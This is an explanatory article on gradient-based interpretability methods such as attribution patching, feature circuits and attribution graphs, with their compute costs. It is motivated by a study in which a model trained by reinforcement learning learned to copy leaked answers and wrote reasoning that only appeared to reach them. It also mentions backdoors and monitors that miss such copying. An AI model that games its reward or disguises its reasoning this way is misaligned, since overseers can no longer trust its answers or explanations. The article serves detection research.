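# Using gradients to find hidden mechanisms in trained neural networks, and computing them cheaply

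## What is a hidden mechanism, and what does a gradient say about it?

A neural network's gradient gives, for each of many internal numbers, how fast the output (or an error score computed from the output) would change if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally, also use them to study why a network gave a particular answer. A network can reach the same answer for different reasons on different occasions, and gradients may help to tell which reason applied. It takes little compute to get gradients for the whole network at once, but they are easy to misread.

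### Weights, activations and the two passes

A network has many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a transformer as giving each token a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks, which are made of neurons, transform the vector at each position separately. Each head, neuron or other component has an activation, a value that, unlike a weight, changes from input to input.

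Running the model from input to output is called the forward pass. The loss then measures how far the output is from a target. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target token, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69. Over a longer response, the token losses add up.

The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer, in reverse. Take a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to produce Y = XW. The backward pass arrives with ∇Y, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and computes two products:

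∇X = ∇Y Wᵀ  and  ∇W = Xᵀ ∇Y

The first, ∇X, is an activation gradient, which backpropagation passes to the previous layer to continue the calculation. The second, ∇W, is a parameter gradient, which training uses to adjust W. Because the formula for ∇W includes X, a parameter gradient combines the activations that entered a layer with the activation gradients that came back to it.

### A right answer by the wrong route

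A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network turns an input into an output. It is hidden when nobody can infer it from the output. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, created a clear example. They took 24,379 maths problems and put the correct answer in front of each question, disguised as the problem's ID. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on these problems by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when they earn a reward. A correct final answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Copying the leaked answer earned the same reward as solving the problem, and the model learned to copy. It failed when they removed the leaked answer or replaced it with a wrong one.

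In one of the problems, two Chinese, two English and three maths books must be arranged on a shelf so that each language pair stays together and no two maths books touch. There are 48 ways to do this. In its written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model sensibly plans to arrange the pairs and then put the maths books in the gaps. But it concludes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, when that product is 96. The model already had the leaked answer, and its working only appears to lead to it.

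Copying of this kind is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward through a flaw in the reward. Other hidden mechanisms arise differently. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present.

### Four signals

The generated text is the easiest signal to obtain. In the bookshelf problem, a careful reader would catch the false sum, and Wang and colleagues report that the language model they used as a monitor relied mostly on such slips. On programming tasks, where the copied solutions came with reasonable-looking explanations, the monitor's F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) stayed below 0.1. Researchers disagree about how far to distrust written reasoning in general. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the usual test,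 which inserts a hint and looks for signs of it in the reasoning, makes chains of thought appear less faithful than they are. That argument bears on how common hidden mechanisms are, but it offers little help with a mechanism that leaves no sign in the text.

Activations measure what the network has represented at a given point. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to detect when the hint changed the answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as a monitor model given the complete reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, they did better than the monitor.

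An activation gradient measures how steeply a chosen score or loss responds to each activation. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, write the three internal signals side by side, for an input x, a target y, a model f, chosen components with activations h, and their weights θ:

- activation values: h(x, y)
- activation gradients: ∇ₕ L(f(x), y)
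- parameter gradients: ∇_θ L(f(x), y)

Both gradients depend on the target through the loss L. Just before a pronoun, a model's activations are the same whichever pronoun follows, but the gradient for "he" differs from the gradient for "she". The choice of target therefore determines which behavior the gradient measures. If the target is badly chosen, the gradient is still precise, but it measures the wrong behavior.

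Parameter gradients measure how the loss on one example would respond to a small change in each weight. A training step on that example would push the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute these gradients for a whole response given its prompt, hypothesising that copied and worked-out answers leave different patterns. Influence functions also start by comparing the parameter gradients of two examples, and they estimate how one example affects the model's behaviour on the other.

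The input, the weights and the target completely determine the gradients, so gradients add no new observations to those from the forward pass. They are useful because they show how a small change in each component would affect one chosen output. Whether this makes a hidden mechanism easier to find has to be tested experimentally.

### Detecting, locating and changing

In the maths example, detecting the mechanism means determining whether the model copied the ID in a given response. Locating it means finding the heads and neurons that carry the leaked number to the answer. Changing it means altering activations or weights so that the model stops copying. Papers often move from claims about one of these to claims about another, although success at one is weak evidence for success at the others.

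Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to identify which option a hint had named from a model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The probes were over 86 per cent accurate in two of the three models, and accuracy stayed high on questions where the model had not followed the hint. So a network can carry information that does not decide its answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a strongly active component may also have no effect, because a later layer can cancel it. Drechsel and Herbold compared methods on 15 tasks and ten language models, and found that methods built on activation values were best at recognising a concept, while methods built on gradients were best at altering the model's behaviour with respect to it.

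### How to check a claim of success

Testing a claim about where a mechanism is located requires intervention. The experimenter replaces one component's activation, runs the rest of the model as usual, and records the change in the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or an average, while activation patching replaces it with the activation from a run on another input. With the maths model, one could run the same problem with the ID 48 and with the ID 51, then copy one head's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves towards 51, that head helps to carry the leaked number. Zhang and colleagues call such tests the gold standard for locating mechanisms, but note that they require a separate forward pass for every component tested.

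Researchers can also plant a mechanism themselves, so that they know what there is to find. Wang, Joshi and colleagues put the leak into the training data and trained control models on the same tasks without it. In another variant, their answer checker accepted any negative number, and the model learned to put a minus sign before its answers. However, a planted loophole that works on every training problem may be cruder and easier to find than one a model learns to exploit in ordinary training.

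Planting a loophole also doesn't show which individual responses used it. To identify them, the same experimenters used counterfactual prompts, and counted a response as hacking if the model succeeded with the correct hint and failed with a wrong one. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the model's answers to each question with and without a hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its own answer, and "aligned" if it chose the hinted option both times. In an aligned case, the model may still have copied the hint, even though it would have chosen the same option unaided. The labels depend on what the model does without the hint, which is good evidence about the computation it performed with the hint, but not conclusive.

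Claims that particular training data produced a behaviour need another test. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) describes the reference method, leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a single example. This method needs a new training run for every example, and it misses interactions between examples. If two identical examples are each enough to produce a behaviour, removing either one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so neither appears responsible.

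### A slope is not a contribution

Two small calculations show what can go wrong when one takes the size of a gradient for the importance of a component.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the first example. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, where the unit has saturated. At x = 2 the slope is therefore zero, so a ranking by gradient puts x at the bottom, even though setting x to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Measuring the slope at x = 0 instead does not help much. The slope there is 1, which predicts that the output will rise by 2 as x goes from 0 to 2, twice the true rise.

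*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input version that is also a problem for interventions. The output is the sum of the inputs, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. The gradients are zero because the sum is above the cap. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. An experimenter who tests one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. An intervention on a model that has a backup for some function can mislead in the same way.

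For the second calculation, let the output be a product of three weights along a single path, g = w₁w₂w₃, with values 1, 2 and 5. The output is 10. The derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two, which gives 10, 5 and 2. The weight of 1 has the largest gradient even though it leaves the signal unchanged, and the weight of 5 has the smallest even though it amplifies the signal most. Replacing each weight in turn with 1 lowers the output by 0, 5 and 8, so ranking the weights by this effect reverses their order by gradient.

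One might object that "contribution" has no single meaning here, and the objection is fair. Setting any one of the three weights to zero destroys the whole output, and by that standard they are equal. But each standard names a definite change to the weight, and a bare gradient names none. It is a local slope, the rate at which the output would begin to change. To estimate an effect one has to multiply it by the change one has in mind:

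change in output ≈ gradient × change in component

Multiplying the slope by the change in a weight gives the exact effect for the product, because the output is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed. Changing each weight to 1 in turn gives 10 × 0 = 0, 5 × (−1) = −5 and 2 × (−4) = −8, which are the true effects. The method fails for the saturated unit because the slope changes between the old value and the new one. Attribution patching applies this multiplication to every component of a network at once, so it fails in the same cases.

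### What the two passes cost

In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. This estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The backward pass needs about twice as many, 4N, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025) explains. These are the two products ∇W and ∇X from above, and each takes as many operations as the forward product. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts only the input gradient for frozen parts of a model, whose weights will not change. Someone who wants only activation gradients can also skip the weight gradients, which reduces the backward pass to about 2N operations per token.

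For a model with 8 billion weights and a text of 1,000 tokens, the forward pass takes about 16 trillion operations. The backward pass adds 16 trillion for activation gradients alone, or 32 trillion with parameter gradients. Testing 1,000 components by intervention would require 1,000 more forward passes, or 16,000 trillion operations. These figures leave out the operations for comparing tokens with one another in the attention heads, which grow with the square of the text's length. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, these operations dominate only when the text has more than eight times as many tokens as the model's vectors have entries, which is around 64,000 tokens for vectors with 8,000 entries.

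Memory is often the tighter limit. Because ∇W contains X, the program has to keep activations from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 intermediate values per token, layer and unit of width, at two bytes each, which gives 2 × 20 × tokens × width × layers bytes. With 64 layers and a width of 8,192, that is 21 megabytes per token, or 21 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary text generation keeps only the attention keys and values, which are at most two values in place of those 20. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for the backward pass by storing a fraction of the activations and recomputing the rest when needed, which takes up to about one more forward pass. Parameter gradients also take a lot of storage, because a full gradient has an entry for every weight. For the model of 8 billion weights, each example's gradient takes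 16 gigabytes at two bytes an entry, as much as the model itself.

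## How does one backward pass estimate the effect of every component?

Activation patching tests one component at a time by replacing its activation with the activation from another input. Attribution patching uses the gradient of a single run to estimate the results of all those tests at once.

### Patching one activation at a time

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains the procedure using two prompts and GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The prompts are otherwise identical, and every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

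The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the number a model gives a candidate token before a final step turns these numbers into probabilities. Much of the model's work on these prompts, such as recognising English and working out that a name comes next, raises both logits about equally, so it cancels in the difference. But the difference still includes any general preference for one name. GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 towards "John", compared with a total difference of about 3, so Nanda recommends averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

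The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its saved clean value. Let the later layers respond as usual.
4. Record how far the score has moved. This is the component's effect.
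5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

Nanda applied this to the residual stream, one layer and one token position at a time. In the early layers, the information that decides the answer is at the name of the person giving the bag. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The test cannot show how the model predicts that a name comes next, because a name comes next in both prompts.

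*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) copies values in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run. The two directions can give different results for the same component. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting either removes the answer. A component that shows no effect in one direction may therefore still matter.

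Testing N components in step 3 takes N extra forward passes for every pair of prompts. Each replacement changes what the later layers compute, so those layers must be rerun for each component. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own forward pass.

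### Replacing the runs with a slope

Let S(a) be the score on the corrupted prompt as a function of one activation a, with all the later layers recomputed. The exact effect of the patch is

effect = S(a_clean) − S(a_corrupted)

A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

S(a_clean) = S(a_corrupted) + ∇ₐS · (a_clean − a_corrupted) + terms in the square and higher powers of the change

Dropping the higher terms leaves the attribution patching formula:

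estimated effect = ∇ₐS · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

The gradient comes from the corrupted run, which is the run that would receive the patch. A head's output is a vector, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse, so a single pass from the score to the first layer computes ∇ₐS for every activation on the way. Each gradient includes the activation's influence through later layers, because the chain rule adds up every path from the activation to the score.

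The calculation takes a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. After that, each component requires only a subtraction and a multiplication. Without the weight gradients, the backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about three forward passes. Nanda counts the backward pass as two forward passes, for a total of four. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 heads, testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times Nanda's total.

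Estimates within one layer can be added. The estimate for a feed-forward block is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, and the estimate for a head over the whole prompt is the sum of the estimates at each position. Adding estimates across layers is a mistake, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads and would be counted twice.

The score must also have a nonzero gradient at the unpatched run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this rules out a popular choice, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero without a patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum. Every gradient there is zero, and the method would estimate that no component has any effect.

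### What each factor contributes

A component gets a high estimate only if it has both a large change in activation and a large gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with grammatical number. After "The keys on the table" the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". Many neurons may take different values on the two prompts without affecting the verb, so their gradients are close to zero. Other neurons may strongly influence the verb but take the same value on both prompts, so they cannot account for the difference between "is" and "are". A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the number of the noun and that response affects the verb.

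Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. To test the selection, they ran the model on a different task and gave the selected neurons the values they would have had on an alternative version of that task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent when they came from different domains.

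So the groups of neurons chosen using the estimates had real and fairly specific effects, in models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 Small. The experiment is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because a group of a thousand or more can have the right effect even if many of the estimates used to choose it are poor.

In this example with invented numbers, a model's score depends on three components, a, b and c, through the formula S = a² + 0.1b + 5c − 5.5. The score is −2.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.9 on the clean one.

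| Component | Corrupted value | Clean value | Change | Gradient | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Component a has the largest effect, even though b changes the most and c has the steepest slope. Multiplying each component's change by its slope correctly ranks a first. The estimates for b and c are exact because the score changes linearly with each. For a, the slope rises from 2 at the corrupted value to 4 at the clean one, and the estimate uses only the slope of 2. Patching in the other direction would use the slope of 4 and give an estimate of −4, while the true effect is −3.

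The error doesn't change the order of the components here, but it sometimes will. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all the components by their estimated effects, then test them with activation patching, starting from the top. Nanda likewise recommends using attribution patching to find hypotheses and then testing them with other methods.

### From components to connections

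A list of important heads does not show which head passes information to which. These connections can be tested because each component reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier components. An experimenter can therefore change one earlier component's contribution to the input of one later component without changing what any other component reads. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this kind of intervention on a chosen route as path patching.

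Edge attribution patching estimates the result. For a connection, or edge, from an early component u to a later component v,

estimated effect = (u_clean − u_corrupted) · (gradient of S with respect to v's input)

The forward passes give the change in each u, and the backward pass gives the gradient at the input of each v, counting only the influence that goes through v. One dot product per pair then gives the estimate. A normalisation step complicates this by rescaling the stream before it enters each component, by an amount that depends on the whole sum. Nanda treats the scale as a constant.

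The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the saving is larger than before. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 connections in the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 when each head is split into four parts. Testing each connection exactly would take more than 79,000 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

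Nanda developed attribution patching while working at Anthropic and credits the team there. The original write-up already extends the method to pairs of heads. The underlying expansion is older, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017. Syed and colleagues used the version for connections to find circuits automatically. They average the absolute value of each estimate over many pairs of prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores.

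Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an earlier method that prunes connections by activation patching and needs a forward pass for each test. They used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. Edge attribution patching was best at recovering the known connections on two tasks, and ACDC was best on the third. Edge attribution patching did this well even though its estimates matched the exact effects only loosely on the task where Syed and colleagues checked them. They acknowledge that circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard, since the people who found them may have missed something.

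### Learned features as components

Heads and neurons are convenient components because they are part of the architecture, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector x in other terms:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Most strengths are zero on any given input. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

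Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat each feature strength and each error term as a component of the model. The formula for the estimate stays the same. Since x moves by v₁ for each unit of f₁, the gradient for f₁ is ∇ₓS · v₁, which is one dot product with a gradient that the backward pass has already computed. (Their own experiments use small models, so they could afford a more accurate version that adds up gradients from ten points.)

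Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. As they note, the comparison is biased towards the features, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the features' advantage, arguing that ordinary neurons give sparse circuits too.

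Marks and colleagues used readable components to correct a classifier that relied on a shortcut. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender always matched profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. They had no second prompt to patch from, so they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. A human judge then picked out the features in the classifier's circuit that were irrelevant to the task. Disabling these raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered the match with gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This required no examples in which gender and profession didn't match, and no advance knowledge of the shortcut.

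### Attribution graphs

The estimates above give each feature's effect on the model's output. Following a computation step by step also requires each feature's direct effect on later features. In an ordinary transformer, the path between two features can pass through many nonlinear operations, so the slope only approximates this effect.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by studying a simpler replacement model. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt under study, they add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, so that the replacement has the same activations and output as the original. They also hold constant the original run's normalisation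 scale factors and its attention patterns, which set how much each head takes from each token.

Only multiplication and addition are then left between one feature and the next. What a feature receives, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = activation of s × derivative of t's input with respect to s

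This is again a gradient times a change, this time from zero. Because the relation is linear, the product is now exact for the replacement model. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as edges.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Such a graph needs no second prompt and shows intermediate steps that a ranking of components would leave out. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model one at a time and measured how later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these effects and the influence in the graphs was 0.72.

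The graph's largest gap is that it takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which year the Second World War ended, and gave it three options. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens just after the letter B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. How much this matters depends on what you want to find out. For the maths model that copied leaked answers, a graph might well show that the number 48 came from the problem's ID. That would be enough to expose the copying, though it wouldn't explain why the heads attended to the ID. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention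 patterns to the graphs.

Another gap is that the graphs show what error terms contribute but not where they come from. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so the refusal could not be traced to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. Explaining why Haiku answers such a question requires knowing why those features are off. Finally, a replacement model that reproduces the original model's activations may still compute them differently, and only interventions on the original can reveal this.

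### Counting the passes

The table compares the computation needed for one pair of prompts in a model with 1,000 heads and in one with a million learned features. Each component counts as a single unit across all token positions. The last entry is for an attribution graph, which uses only one prompt.

| What one wants to know | 1,000 heads | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of every component | 1,002 forward passes | 1,000,002 forward passes |
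| Estimated effect of every component | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Exact effect of every connection | up to 500,000 forward passes | up to 500 billion forward passes |
| Estimated effect of every connection | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, and 1 backward per active feature |

In practice, nobody would need a million forward passes, because a feature that is zero in both runs has no change to test. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A prompt of 20 tokens then has about 4,700 active features, counting each position separately. A full attribution graph needs about 4,700 backward passes, which take at least as much compute as testing each feature by intervention. Backward passes save compute on the connections between features, because 4,700 features form about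 11 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the compute further by working back from the output and running backward passes only for the most influential features.

Learned features also require computation that a count of passes leaves out. With activation vectors of 4,096 entries, computing the strengths of a million features takes about 8 billion operations per token, or half a forward pass in a model with 8 billion weights. Researchers must also first train the dictionary of features, a step that heads and neurons don't require. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for the one with 9 billion. Researchers can then reuse the trained dictionary for any number of prompts, and the library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit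 tracing tools* (2025) produces attribution graphs for several popular open models.

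## When is the one-pass estimate wrong, and what does a better one cost?

Attribution patching relies on a slope measured before the patch, so its estimates can be far off when the score doesn't change linearly with the patch. Researchers have proposed many fixes, but each needs extra computation or changes what the estimate measures. The baseline for comparing their computation is activation patching, which measures each component's effect exactly and takes one forward pass per component.

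### Three sources of error

An attention head scores each token by multiplying a query vector from the current position by that token's key vector. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 6. The weight on the preferred token is 0.998, and the slope there is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers that token's score by 12, its weight falls to 0.002, but the slope predicts a fall of just 0.03. In the open model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many components that attribution patching ranked far too low. Queries and keys were especially common among them, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a great deal.

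Another error arises when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

The third source of error is curvature in the layers downstream of the component. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than with no correction. Examining a component alone is therefore not enough to judge whether its estimate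 is accurate.

Underestimates do more harm than overestimates because only the top-ranked components get exact tests, which catch overestimates but miss any component whose estimate was too low to make the list.

### AtP\*

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a version of attribution patching, AtP\*, that addresses the first two errors. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

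estimated effect = (patched weights − original weights) · (gradient of the output score with respect to the weights)

In the two-token example, this replaces the predicted fall of 0.03 with the true fall of 0.995. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the component with effects of 10 and −9 is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 10.1 / 11, or about 0.92. This is close to the true total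 of 1 only by luck, but any value of that size would get the component tested. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

For attention components in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the query and key fix. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that attribution patching had ranked much too low. Of the three most prominent, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation were the cause, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. The query and key fix, which takes little compute, therefore has better evidence, and GradDrop is mainly useful for studying a single pair of prompts.

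Even with these fixes, an important component may still rank near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues check for this by patching random subsets of the components. For each low-ranked component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of anything the ranking missed. The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together. Claiming that no other component carries a leaked answer requires a limit like this, not just a list of high-scoring components.

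### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients replace the single slope with an average over the whole change. If δ is the change in the activation a, then

estimated effect = δ · (average of the gradient at n points between a and a + δ)

In the earlier example of a² and a patch from 1 to 2, the average slope is 3, and multiplying it by the change of 1 gives the exact effect of 3. The average slope also gives the correct effect for the saturated unit 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

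One can apply integrated gradients to a single component, moving it along its path while holding the others fixed. The result converges on the exact effect as the number of points, n, grows, but each component needs its own n forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. They call this infeasible. Measuring every head's exact effect by patching takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, or about one GPU-day at the same speed, so this form of integrated gradients cannot save compute over the test it approximates.

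The alternative is to move all the components together, which takes n forward and n backward passes however many components there are. EAP-IG, the usual version for connections, works this way. This saves compute, but the resulting scores don't estimate the effect of patching each component alone. Suppose the score is the product xy, and both x and y go from 0 to 1. Patching both raises the score by 1, and the joint path gives each of them ½, which is a sensible way to share the credit. Activation patching would give each of them 0, because patching either one alone doesn't change the score.

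A straight path with few points can also waste many of them where the gradient is close to zero. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined one connection on a name-completion task like the one with John and Mary. With five points, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method bends the path to avoid such regions. It starts from the clean activation, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. After k steps, the method averages the score's gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the full change in activation. Each step needs one gradient to choose the direction and another for the average, and it cannot start until the previous step has finished.

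EAP-GP improved the faithfulness of circuits by up to 17.7 per cent over earlier gradient methods, on six tasks with three sizes of GPT-2. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a behaviour, and it is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own. The result supports using EAP-GP to choose connections, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated effects are accurate, because an exact calculation includes the flat stretches. For the saturated unit above, a path that avoided the flat half would give an average slope of 1 and an effect of 2, twice the true value.

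### Replacing slopes with ratios

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, and is designed to keep the total constant. The backward pass then produces a propagation coefficient for each component instead of a gradient. As in attribution patching, multiplying the coefficient by the change in activation gives the estimate.

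The rule for activation functions shows why this can help. Many models pass a neuron's input x through the GELU function, which multiplies x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1. At x = −0.75 the output is −0.17, the lowest point of the curve, so the slope is almost zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting x to 0 will have almost no effect, but the output rises by 0.17. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, here 0.23, and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. For a patch to x = 1, it predicts a rise of 0.40, while the true rise is 1.01. RelP's estimate is exact only for a patch to zero, but in this example it is closer than attribution patching's for both patches.

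The other rules hold the normalisation scale and the attention weights constant, and halve the coefficient where two signals multiply each other. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching, but someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of name prompts in eight models. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. One likely reason is that RelP treats attention weights as constant, so it misses any effect a component has by redirecting attention. Estimates can also correlate highly with the exact effects while all being too large or too small by the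 same factor, though this matters little for a ranking. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of learned features chosen by RelP were about as faithful as those chosen by ten-point integrated gradients.

### Correcting for curvature

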